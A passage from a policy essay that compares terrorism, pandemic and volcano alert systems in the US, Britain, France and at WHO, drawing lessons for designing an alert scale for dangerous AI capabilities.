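The department issued no alert of either kind in the system's first four and a half years. By October 2015 its Twitter account for alerts had 23,500 followers but had never posted a tweet (Federal News Network's *DHS rethinks the terror alert system it never used*). Jeh Johnson, then homeland security secretary, thought the bar for an alert was too high because it required a specific, credible threat to the country (WGBH's *U.S. Will Launch New National Alert System For Terrorist Threats*, 2015).

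The written rules were looser than that, since an elevated alert did not require a known time or place. The Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011) also allowed for an alert after an attack if others might follow. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 seems to have met that last condition, since the bombers remained at large for several days.

Cohen, the system's former manager, gave a different explanation in *Jeh Johnson wrong on DHS terror alert system*. He wrote that officials had considered alerts after Boston and around anniversaries of the 2001 attacks, but each time decided that other channels, such as intelligence bulletins and conference calls, would reach the right people better. He added that they had always expected public alerts to be extremely rare. Cohen was defending his own record, but his account explains why the department issued no alert after Boston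 better than Johnson's does.

Officials may also prefer silence when they do have specific information. *13 years later still* describes an exercise about a terrorist cell that planned to attack the American financial sector with a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. The participants all opposed telling the public, and they may have feared tipping off the cell or starting a panic. If real officials think the same way, few threats will lead to a public alert, because vague ones do not qualify and investigators want to keep specific ones quiet. An AI alert could have a similar problem, since a public warning about an unfixed jailbreak would reveal to attackers which model to try.

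### The bulletins

After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, Johnson wanted an "intermediate level". He was worried that people inspired by terrorist groups, but not members of them, might act without any warning intelligence agencies could detect. On 16 December he introduced the bulletin, which describes general trends and can be issued without a specific threat. The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* kept the two existing alerts unchanged, so the bulletin became the new lowest level.

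The first bulletin ran for six months, to 16 June 2016, and cited no credible, specific threat (CBS News' *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category To Terror Alert System*). The second followed the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that month. The next, the Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin*, opened by stating that the department's basic assessment "has not changed". CNN's *Terror Alert Systems Fast Facts* describes the bulletins as six-monthly and records another renewal in May 2017. Alejandro Mayorkas, a later secretary of the department, renewed the warning of a "continued heightened threat environment" in the seventh bulletin since January 2021 (Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*).

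By then the bulletins had largely brought back the vague standing warning. The department issued them for the whole country, named no target and mostly asked people to be vigilant. The expiry dates did not prevent this, because the department could renew a bulletin without new evidence. The bulletin of late 2016 continued without the change in circumstances that was supposed to be required to extend an alert.

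The bulletins were better than the yellow level in some ways. Each one gave reasons, and officials had to write a new one every few months. The 2017 bulletin described vehicle attacks, information that a council planning a street festival could use. But many readers probably missed the distinction between a bulletin and an alert, since even the security trade press called bulletins terrorism alerts in its headlines.

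The latest public bulletin appears to be that of 22 June 2025, which followed American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities. It warned that pro-Iranian hackers would probably carry out low-level cyberattacks on American networks and that hackers linked to the Iranian government might also attack them (George Washington University's *June 22, 2025* (2025)). Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) carried the department's statement that there were no specific credible threats. This bulletin was more useful than its predecessors because it concerned a particular conflict. It also expired on its printed date, 22 September.

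On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger attack on Iran, and the department published no bulletin. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called the silence hard to justify. The NTAS website carried a notice that it had not been updated since 17 February because the department's funding had lapsed. A visitor who saw no warning could not tell whether officials saw no danger or had stopped maintaining the page. An alert with an expiry date carries the same risk, because it can lapse through neglect as well as by decision.

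The department did send a warning to police forces about lone attackers and cyberattacks. Police in New York, Washington and Los Angeles stepped up patrols, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026). This supports Cohen's view that officials can act without a public alert. But private warnings can be held back too, as the White House did a week later with another bulletin meant for state and local police. An administration official told Reuters that the bulletin was badly written and needed a review for accuracy (Dawn's *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*, 2026).

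In September 2026 the public learned of federal concerns about the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks through a bulletin that journalists had seen (ABC News, *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary*, 2026). By December 2026 there was no sign of a newer public bulletin. The department seems never to have issued an elevated or imminent alert in more than fifteen years.

### The British threat and response levels

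Britain began publishing its threat level after the London bombings of July 2005, when a parliamentary committee asked for a more open system. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a group of government intelligence analysts, sets the national level. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, sets a separate level in Northern Ireland for terrorism related to the conflict there.

JTAC's analysts consider the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act. They rarely have reliable information about a specific plot, so they usually work from fragments and comparisons with earlier attacks. American officials, by contrast, have waited for specific, reliable information.

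Guidance for government bodies and businesses pairs the five threat levels with three response levels.

| Threat level | Likelihood of an attack | Response level | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Highly unlikely | Normal | Routine security |
| Moderate | Possible, but not likely | Normal | Routine security |
| Substantial | Likely | Heightened | Extra measures that an organisation can sustain, suited to its own weak points |
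| Severe | Highly likely | Heightened | The same |
| Critical | Highly likely in the near future | Exceptional | Maximum security against specific threats |

JTAC raised the national level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, after a man stabbed people earlier that week in Golders Green, a part of north London with a large Jewish population. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) says the level also rose because the danger from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups had been growing for some time. The level was still severe on 22 September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026), and JTAC does not appear to have changed it since. In October the head of MI5 again said that extreme right-wing terrorism was driving much of the increase (Anadolu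 Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*).

The change had little automatic effect, since substantial and severe share a response level. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the public to be vigilant. The government also announced another £25 million to protect Jewish communities. The money paid for more police patrols and for security at synagogues and schools. It probably mattered more than the new level, but ministers decided on it after the attacks rather than taking it from a list of measures agreed in advance.

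One possible reason the level stayed at substantial while the danger was growing is that five levels are coarse, so the danger can increase a good deal before it crosses a boundary. But JTAC has raised the national level nine times since August 2006, and at least six of those rises came soon after an attack, including one in Vienna. Analysts should take attacks into account because they are strong evidence about the danger, but a level that rises mostly after attacks gives people little advance warning. The best counterexample is the rise to critical on 10 August 2006, when police had broken up the plot against airliners before it killed anyone.

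Britain has been much better than the United States was at lowering its level. JTAC has lowered it nine times, although British levels have no expiry date and depend on regular reviews. The level has reached critical four times and never stayed there for more than four days. Cost may partly explain this, as with the American orange alerts. JTAC's independence probably helps too, since its analysts do not have to defend the decision to voters.

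Lowering the level still carries a risk. On 27 May 2017, five days after the Manchester Arena bombing, JTAC lowered the level from critical to severe. A week later, attackers killed eight people around London Bridge, and journalists asked whether the reduction had been a mistake. It was not an obvious mistake, because severe still meant that an attack was highly likely. But the episode may make it harder to lower the level to moderate, which would mean telling the public that an attack was not likely. The national level has not been moderate in twenty years, so the bottom of the British scale has gone unused, much like green and blue in the United States.

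There is little good evidence on whether the British public understands or trusts the levels. Few people could guess from the names alone that "severe" is worse than "substantial" but less serious than "critical". The definitions are clearer than the American colours because they describe a likelihood. The Home Office also gave a period for the latest level, explaining that an attack was highly likely in the next six months. With a stated period, outsiders could check over many years whether attacks were more common at severe than at substantial.

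### Vigipirate

France simplified its alert scale and then partly reversed the change. Its national security alert plan, Vigipirate, dates from 1978 and from 2003 had coloured levels from yellow to scarlet, each with its own security measures. Red meant a high chance of attack and allowed measures that would significantly disrupt daily life. France went to red after the London bombings of July 2005 and stayed there until February 2014, apart from five days at scarlet after shootings in Toulouse and Montauban.

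In 2014 the French government cut its terrorism alert scale to two levels, "vigilance" and "attack alert". The following January, gunmen attacked the offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris. The government raised the Paris region and neighbouring Picardy to attack alert. Picardy returned to vigilance within a week, but the Paris region stayed at the higher level. In December 2016 the government added a middle level for heightened security and renamed the top one "attack emergency".

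France and the United States each started with two levels and added a third within five years. France probably did so because a region facing a long period of danger needed something between ordinary vigilance and the response to an attack. This is modest evidence that governments want a middle level once they have to use a scale in practice, but it does not show that the added level made anyone safer.

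### Silence and background noise

The choice between the American and British approaches depends partly on the audience. A shopping centre's security manager can use a standing level when deciding how many guards to employ next year. Most other people have nothing to do differently when the level is severe, and after months of it they may stop noticing. A dated alert suits them better because it can include instructions and an end date. But it is useful only if officials are willing to issue it. After several years without one, nobody can tell whether the threshold is sensible or officials dislike public warnings.

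The Zero Energy result would fit the British system more easily than the American one. It showed a dangerous capability but did not identify an attacker, target or date, so American officials would probably have issued a bulletin at most. British analysts already assess capability and intention separately within one judgement, and they could raise the threat level because capability had grown. But British guidance ties the response to the threat level, so hospitals would be expected to maintain heightened security even after patching their systems. An AI scale would need to let officials relax the response on separate evidence, such as completed patches, even if the threat level had not fallen.

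## The World Health Organization: pandemic phases and the single-step emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used both a scale of alert levels and an emergency declaration that is either in force or not. In April 2009 it applied both to the same influenza outbreak. The scale measured how far the virus had spread but not how ill it made people, and critics later accused WHO of exaggerating a mild disease. WHO no longer ties the levels to what governments should do. In January 2020, WHO's advisers could not agree whether COVID-19 justified an emergency declaration, and they asked for an option between declaring an emergency and not declaring one. Member states eventually added a second step, but above the existing declaration instead of below it.

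### Six phases of spread

WHO introduced its pandemic phases in 1999 and redefined them in *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009). Each phase applied worldwide once the director-general announced it.

| Phase | What has happened | Estimated chance of a pandemic | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Uncertain | Write and rehearse national plans |
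| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Uncertain | The same |
| 3 | The virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters in people | Uncertain | The same |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Medium to high | Contain the outbreak quickly |
| 5 | Two countries in one WHO region have sustained outbreaks | High to certain | Carry out national pandemic plans, or get ready to |
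| 6 | A country in another region has them too | Pandemic in progress | The same |

Unlike the colour-coded American terrorism alerts, most of these phases had triggers that an outsider could check against reported cases. WHO had only three lists of recommended measures for the six phases: one for phases 1 to 3, one for phase 4, and one for phases 5 and 6.

The phase definitions did not include severity. WHO planned to rate it separately as mild, intermediate or severe, using evidence such as the share of patients who died. It also cautioned governments about tying their own measures directly to a global rating.

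The planners had mostly been thinking about H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. If a virus like that began to spread easily, a great many people would die, so a measure of spread probably seemed enough. But it gave odd results for milder viruses. A virus no worse than ordinary winter flu would reach phase 6 once it had caused sustained outbreaks in three countries across two regions, while H5N1 fitted phase 3.

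### H1N1 in the spring of 2009

The virus that arrived was H1N1, which newspapers called swine flu. A committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the American Institute of Medicine, later reconstructed the agency's decisions in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

On 25 April 2009, after outbreaks in Mexico and the United States, an emergency committee of outside experts met by telephone. On its advice, the director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency but left the pandemic phase at 3. WHO put the redefined phases on its website the same day, so health ministries had to learn the scale while WHO was already using it.

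Two days later, laboratories had also confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain, and Chan moved to phase 4. The main action at phase 4 was rapid containment, in which health workers quarantine people around the first outbreak and give them antiviral drugs before the virus can spread further. WHO had designed the phase for an outbreak that began in one place and moved slowly. But the committee that recommended phase 4 advised at the same meeting that containment was no longer possible.

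WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April, when there were 148 confirmed cases in nine countries. Chan consulted only three members of the emergency committee, who agreed that the virus had technically already met the definition. The declaration led WHO to immediately begin sending three million courses of antiviral drugs to Mexico and 71 poorer countries.

The next step, to phase 6, took six weeks. At WHO's annual assembly in May, several countries pleaded with it not to take that step without good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee, recalled that the move had "a number of ramifications" and that the committee's members wanted to be absolutely certain. By 9 June laboratories had confirmed 26,563 cases in 73 countries. On 11 June the committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6, and Chan announced it that evening.

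WHO officials tried to keep people from reading phase 6 as a measure of severity. Keiji Fukuda, who led the technical response, told reporters beforehand that it would mean wider spread, not more serious illness, though he could see why people would expect a higher number to mean more concern. Chan said in her announcement that the pandemic looked moderate and that most patients recovered without treatment. WHO then held fewer press conferences, which Fineberg's committee considered a mistake. The spoken qualifications did little to offset the news that the world was at the top of a six-point scale.

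### The vaccine contracts

In its guidance, WHO recommended the same measures for phase 5 and phase 6. The move to phase 6 still mattered because some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6.

A contract like this reserves part of a factory's output before anyone knows which virus will arrive. Governments had good reason to sign one, because the world's factories could not make enough vaccine for everyone in time, and a government that waited to negotiate might find the supply already sold. An advantage of using WHO's phase as the trigger was that neither the buyer nor the seller controlled it.

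But phase 6 was the wrong trigger for deciding how much vaccine to buy, since it would activate the contract however mild the disease was. WHO seems to have recognized that phases were a poor basis for vaccine decisions. Because production takes so long, its guidance did not tie the factories' switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine to a change of phase, but the contracts made vaccine purchases depend on the phases anyway.

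The first doses arrived in the autumn. By the time supplies were plentiful, people in some countries had lost interest, and tests had shown that one dose, rather than the expected two, was usually enough. Some governments had vaccine left over, while many people in poorer countries had little or none.

A trigger based on severity might not have prevented the waste, because nobody knew how severe the disease was when governments had to place their orders. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, and the upper part of that range turned out to be about five times too high. A large order could have been reasonable at the time even if it looked foolish later. A better contract would have reserved the capacity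 at phase 6 and let governments reduce their orders as evidence about severity came in.

Estimates of H1N1's worldwide death toll range from 105,700 to 395,600, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. A fairly mild flu season causes about as many deaths. But H1N1 killed many more children and young adults than ordinary flu does, so its victims lost more years of life.

### The accusations of 2010

In June 2010 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation showing that some scientists who had helped prepare WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had not disclosed this. The British MP Paul Flynn went further in a report to the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, accusing health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason.

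Both sets of critics discussed a change to WHO's website. One page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but WHO removed the phrase in 2009 without notice or explanation. The Council of Europe cited the removal as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe.

Chan denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. WHO said that its official definition of a pandemic had always depended on spread and that the web page had been wrong. This was accurate about the phases, but it did not explain how anyone was supposed to know which description to believe.

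Fineberg's committee heard evidence from both Flynn and the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee. It found no sign that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of it. The committee had free access to internal documents, although a sceptic might discount its finding because WHO had appointed it. The timing also supports the finding, since WHO would hardly have waited six weeks at phase 5, while cases spread to 73 countries, if it had been trying to activate vaccine contracts. Eight of the emergency committee's 15 members and one adviser answered the review's questions. None thought that phase 6 had come too early, and some thought it had come too late.

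The committee was much more critical of WHO's secrecy. WHO kept the names of the emergency committee's members confidential until it declared the pandemic over on 10 August 2010. The public learned only then that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had judged that none was serious enough to exclude anyone. It may have been right, but for more than a year outsiders could not check. Mackenzie still defended anonymity because he had seen how hard companies and governments pressed known advisers during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

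WHO had published its criteria and largely followed them, but it faced much the same suspicion as the American officials who had published no criteria for their colour-coded terrorism alerts. Clear triggers are therefore not enough to prevent suspicion when the advisers' identities are secret and somebody profits from a higher level. If an AI alert level activated a government contract for defensive software, the companies selling it would want the level to rise, so the officials and experts who set the level would have to declare their interests at the start.

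### Fineberg's findings on phases and severity

The committee made two main criticisms of the scale itself. It called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because there were more stages than different responses, and suggested cutting the six phases to three: a baseline, an alert phase and a pandemic. It also thought the phases were more useful for planning before a pandemic than for managing one. The unworkable containment measure at phase 4 supports this second criticism.

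The second criticism was that WHO had never given a consistent and measurable account of severity. The committee wanted WHO to keep severity out of the definition of a pandemic and publish a separate assessment of it as early as possible, revising it as evidence arrived and stating how confident it was. Words such as "mild" and "severe" would have numerical definitions based on measures like hospital admissions and deaths. WHO would practise on ordinary flu every winter so that its staff knew how to use the measures when a new virus came.

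The practice runs are the best part of this proposal because they would produce a record of past ratings that officials could judge a new one against. British testers could start building such a record for AI by rating every new model, including the harmless ones, on the same measures.

An AI scale could also repeat the error of 2009 if officials raised the alert each time another model passed a capability test. Two models had solved the Zero Energy network by December 2026, and others will probably follow. The number of models with a capability, like the number of countries with a virus, is a poor guide to how much harm each model or virus could do. Officials would need to estimate that harm separately, with all the uncertainty that Fineberg's committee described.

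### Global phases without national actions

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and a transition back to normal. The new phases reflected both a virus's spread and the disease it causes. WHO also stopped linking phases to what individual countries should do.

WHO (2013) explained that the global phase averaged the situation across all countries, so it could not show what was happening in any one of them. During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still making plans. Each government was therefore meant to base its decisions on its own circumstances. WHO (2017) kept this separation, which it called "uncoupling global phases from national actions".

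The change fixed a problem with the old scale, which moved countries with no cases up to phase 6 on the same evening as Mexico. But a global phase no longer comes with a set of actions, so when the world enters the alert phase, a health minister still has to work out what to do.

Fewer people may now misuse the phases because less depends on them, but it is less clear that they are still worth announcing. A national AI alert would have a milder version of the same difficulty, because one number would average across hospitals, banks and AI developers. The government could still tie measures to levels by writing a separate list of measures for each group.

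### The declaration and its single step

WHO's other instrument is the public health emergency of international concern. It comes from the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind almost every country. The director-general can declare an emergency if an event is extraordinary, puts other countries at risk through international spread, and may need a coordinated response, but must first take advice from an emergency committee.

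The Regulations also set a lower threshold for reporting events to WHO. A country must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects health, it is unusual or unexpected, it is likely to spread across borders, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

Late in 2009, researchers in Geneva tested these criteria by sending ten invented events to the responsible officials around the world and asking which ones they would report. Officials from 142 countries replied. The median agreement was 80 per cent on events that deserved a report, but only 55 per cent, close to an even split, on events that did not. The criteria helped officials recognise alarming events but did little to help them judge borderline ones. The errors tended towards reporting too much, as the designers had intended. A duty on AI developers to report dangerous capabilities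 would probably produce the same pattern.

After the director-general declares an emergency, WHO issues temporary recommendations. These lapse after three months unless WHO extends them, but the emergency has no such limit. The one for polio, declared in May 2014, was still in force eleven years later. The recommendations are not binding, and the Regulations contain no penalties for ignoring their rules. Fineberg's committee called the lack of penalties the Regulations' most important structural weakness.

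From 27 April 2009 WHO recommended that countries not close their borders or restrict travel, but governments ignored this advice almost at once. In a survey of 56 countries, two admitted denying entry to people from affected countries, six had restricted imports of animals or goods, and half had advised their citizens against travel to affected countries. Several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although pork could not transmit the virus, and one ordered a cull of all its pigs. The Regulations required any government that seriously disrupted travel or trade to give WHO its reasons, but apparently none did so without being asked.

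A country that reports an outbreak therefore risks heavy losses if WHO declares an emergency, whatever WHO recommends to other countries, so it has a reason to lobby against a declaration. WHO also had reason to declare emergencies sparingly, because each declaration took a lot of work. By 2011 it had declared only one, for H1N1, though Fineberg's committee thought that other outbreaks might have qualified, including cholera in Haiti and Nipah virus in Bangladesh. The committee worried that governments would come to think declarations were only for events as rare as a global influenza pandemic.

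### January 2020

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020. It was still divided after two days, as Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decided not to declare an international emergency. He said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. This was in effect an intermediate alert level, but it was improvised at a press conference and had no measures attached.

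The committee blamed the yes-or-no form of the decision as well as the evidence. In WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), it criticized the "restrictive binary nature" of the declaration and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which it thought would better reflect an outbreak's severity and the measures required.

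A week later, on 30 January, Tedros declared the emergency. Even then, the committee asked WHO to keep exploring an intermediate level and to find a way to create one without renegotiating the Regulations. It presumably feared that renegotiation would take years, as it later did.

The week's delay is less important than it seems, because an independent panel found in 2021 that many countries failed to act even after the declaration. They began to take the danger seriously only when WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic in March 2020, according to CIDRAP's *WHA approves new IHR amendments, resets timeline for pandemic agreement negotiations*. The declaration was already the highest alert WHO could issue, and the word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the Regulations at that time.

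This became the main argument for a higher level, but the evidence for it is mixed. By the time Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, Italy had gone into lockdown and its hospitals were overflowing, so governments may have reacted more to events in Italy than to the word "pandemic".

### A new step at the top

Member states set up a working group in 2022 to amend the Regulations and submitted more than 300 proposals, according to Think Global Health. Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* records that the intermediate alert was still under discussion in 2023, when negotiators moved it to informal meetings. A spring 2024 draft had one step below the existing declaration and one above it. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* describes an "early action alert", which WHO could issue for an event that did not qualify as an international emergency, and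 a "pandemic emergency" for the worst cases.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024 with the higher step but without the early action alert. They came into force on 19 September 2025.

A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely within and between countries, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also be overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of both, and it must require rapid, coordinated international action.

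This definition corrects the main fault of the old phases by requiring more than wide spread. In June 2009, H1N1 would have met the condition on spread but might well have failed the one on health systems. Because the definition also covers high risk, the director-general can act before the harm occurs. An AI scale could copy that wording, although judging what counts as high risk would be just as difficult.

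Declaring the new level may also come to trigger supply commitments automatically. Under a separate Pandemic Agreement that member states adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* explains that the agreement cannot open for signature until countries settle an annex on sharing viruses and the benefits from them. The talks were still blocked in the spring of 2026, according to Mediafax's *De la Ebola la hantavirus*. If they succeed, the agreement would partly reverse the financial incentive of 2009, because manufacturers would have to give away some of their output once WHO declared the higher level.

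During his first term, Donald Trump blamed WHO for raising the alarm over COVID-19 too slowly. His second administration rejected the amendments in July 2025 as a threat to American sovereignty, and the country formally left WHO early in 2026. The sovereignty objection is weak against the new level, because WHO's recommendations remain non-binding in a pandemic emergency. But a global alarm is less useful without the United States, which has so many laboratories and vaccine factories.

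WHO does not appear to have declared a pandemic emergency. The closest test of that category was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda in May 2026. WHO declared an international emergency after 80 deaths but found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, as The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026) reported. That type of Ebola was extremely dangerous and had no approved vaccine or treatment, but the risk of spread was highest for neighbouring countries.

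In that case the extra step was useful even though WHO did not use it. Because the old declaration was now the middle level of a scale, WHO could tell the world that the outbreak was serious but not another COVID-19.

### The argument over a lower step

The higher step would not help a committee that was split, as the one in January 2020 was, over whether an outbreak met the threshold for an ordinary declaration. That threshold has not changed, so the director-general would again have to choose between declaring an emergency and issuing no formal alert.

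Supporters of the early action alert wanted it to fill this gap. Experts who doubted that an outbreak was an international emergency could still have recommended more testing at hospitals or an urgent search for travellers with symptoms. The affected country might have resisted a modest alert less than a full emergency. WHO could also have issued the alert sooner, which matters when cases double every few days.

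The argument against an intermediate level rests on how governments responded to the existing alarm. According to Devex, an earlier review committee on the Regulations had warned that such a level would not fix countries' failure to act on WHO's advice. If many governments did little after the emergency declaration on 30 January 2020, a lower-level alert on 23 January probably would not have led them to do more.

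A lower step might also have delayed the declaration itself, because a divided committee could easily have agreed on the middle option and stayed there for another fortnight. A modest alert might not spare the affected country, either. The governments that banned Mexican pork had been told there was no need, and they would probably have ignored the distinctions in a new alert system too.

Politics may have mattered as much as these arguments. Poorer countries wanted guarantees of vaccines and money, and had less reason to want another alert that could bring trade restrictions on them. A pandemic emergency could trigger the sharing of supplies, while an early action alert would mostly have brought them earlier scrutiny.

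The warning about inaction is the strongest objection, but it applies to an alert at any level that is not tied to specific actions. Governments ignored the January 2020 declaration partly because it required little of them. A lower alert that released money for testing, or that hospitals had agreed to act on, might have worked better than a more forceful announcement. This is a guess, because states never tried it.

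The evidence before the committee on 23 January resembled the Zero Energy result more than it did the pandemic that followed. The signs of danger were clear, but experts disagreed in good faith about what those signs implied. An AI scale with only emergency levels would leave officials in the same position as that committee.

AI developers would share some of Mexico's reasons for staying quiet. A company that reports a dangerous capability in its own model may lose customers or receive an order like the one Anthropic received in June, while a competitor that tests less carefully has nothing to report. A low alert level would encourage reporting only if its measures were mild and applied to every developer with a similar model.

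## Volcano alert levels: grading a danger before it arrives

Volcanologists routinely have to judge a danger from its early signs, as the WHO committee did with an outbreak in January 2020. Earthquakes, swelling ground and gas can mean that magma is rising, but the magma often stops before it reaches the surface, and some eruptions begin with almost no warning. Observatories in many countries summarise these signs as an alert level. Researchers can check past levels against the dates of eruptions, and the levels' track record is fairly poor.

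### Four levels and a separate colour

The US Geological Survey has used the same alert scale at all five of its volcano observatories since 2006. According to Big Island Video News (2022), the agency chose terms that mirror the National Weather Service's for storms and floods. Airlines get a separate colour code for the danger to aircraft.

| Level on the ground | Usual aviation colour | State of the volcano |
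|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity, no eruption |
| Advisory | Yellow | Elevated unrest |
| Watch | Orange | Escalating unrest that may lead to an eruption at an uncertain time, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption that is imminent, under way or suspected |

Scientists in Alaska developed the aviation colour codes after a Boeing 747 flew into ash from the Redoubt volcano and narrowly avoided a crash. The ground alert level and the aviation colour usually change together, but they can differ. USGS gives the example of an ash plume that drifts into air routes but drops little ash on towns, which could justify a "watch" on the ground and "red" for aviation. An AI scale could likewise set separate levels for hospitals and banks if a new capability threatened only one of them.

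A volcano at "watch" may or may not be erupting, so residents also need the text that comes with the level. Kīlauea in Hawaii, for example, was at watch while it was erupting in November 2022. Alaska Volcano Observatory's *New alert system for volcanic activity* says that every announcement will include an explanation of the activity and the hazards to expect. Scientists at Mount St Helens relied on text even more in 1980. They found that a scale modelled on weather warnings could not keep up with rapid changes, so they issued written statements of current conditions and outlooks for the next several weeks.

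Some American volcanoes have too few instruments to show whether their activity is normal. The Alaska observatory lists these as "unassigned" until satellites, distant seismometers or eyewitnesses detect something. This is better than calling them normal, and an untested AI model should have a similar label.

### Why scientists use judgement

The four definitions contain no numbers, so they leave room for judgment. *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) used interviews from 2007 to 2009 at the five American observatories to examine how scientists chose a level in practice. The data were often too uncertain to determine the level, and changing it could have serious social consequences. Scientists therefore consulted people locally and considered social and political factors as well as the volcano's activity. As a result, the observatories applied the standard scale differently.

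A needless evacuation can be very costly. In 1976 officials on Guadeloupe moved 73,000 people away from the La Soufrière volcano for nine months, and the eruption they feared never came. At Sinabung in 2013, Indonesian scientists did not raise the alert to the highest level even when ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were at risk. They waited until part of the volcano was likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would be in proportion to the danger.

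This is sensible if the level determines who has to leave home. But it makes the level harder to interpret, because an outsider cannot tell whether a low level means a quiet volcano or a reluctance to evacuate. Fearnley recommends better communication between scientists and the people who use the levels, rather than tighter definitions. Papale makes a more basic objection in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, that the levels imply more ability to predict eruptions than scientists' knowledge of a volcano supports. Publishing a probability would partly solve both problems, because scientists could estimate the chance of an eruption and leave officials to decide what to do.

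### The record of 194 eruptions

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compares alert levels with eruptions between 1990 and 2013. From an initial 291 eruptions, it keeps the 194 with continuous alert-level records, at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries. It tracks the level from 30 days before each eruption until its end, and sorts the results into five categories.

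| Category | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not change before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, but fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not high enough | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |

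Winson and colleagues count the last two categories as accurate, which gives a success rate of 19 per cent. That is a generous count, because in the "almost" cases the level had often risen only one step above normal.

They also report that 55 per cent of alerts were appropriate, a much better figure that measures something different. It includes alerts for unrest that died down without an eruption, which made up a third of all alerts, or about 59. It leaves out the 75 missed eruptions, since no alert was issued for them. Including those lowers the figure to about 38 per cent.

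Winson and colleagues treat the 59 alerts as appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. That is fair for a scale that describes activity, but a family that had to leave home would probably call such an alert a false alarm. Observatories raised the level about 102 times either before an eruption or without one, and only 38 of those alerts were still in place when an eruption began. By this stricter test, more than six in ten were false alarms, a slightly lower rate than for American tornado warnings.

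Misses were even more common. Observatories gave no warning, or warned too late, for 151 eruptions. Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise levels more freely, even under considerable scientific uncertainty.

This advice would help only where there are warning signs to act on. Many small eruptions are steam explosions with few or no detectable warning signs, and 154 of the 194 eruptions were in the smallest size classes. Observatories missed 42 per cent of these 154, compared with 26 per cent of the 34 eruptions in the next size class.

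Better instruments seem to make alerts more accurate. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14 per cent of eruptions had an accurate alert, compared with 43 per cent at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and other equipment. Better-equipped observatories probably also had more staff, which may explain part of the difference. Alerts were not clearly more accurate at volcanoes that erupted more often, so experience seems to have made less difference than one might expect.

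### Ontake at level 1

On 27 September 2014, Mount Ontake in central Japan erupted while many hikers were near the summit. It killed 58 people and left five missing, according to *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. The Japan Meteorological Agency had kept the volcano at level 1, the lowest, which it then labelled "normal". Raising it to level 2 would have put the area near the crater off limits, as The Japan Times (2017) explains, but officials did not do so.

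Survivors and bereaved families sued the national government and Nagano prefecture. They argued that the agency had recorded more volcanic earthquakes before the eruption and that its own criteria required it to raise the alert to level 2. In 2022 a district court found that officials had breached their duty of care, but it did not find that the breach had caused the deaths.

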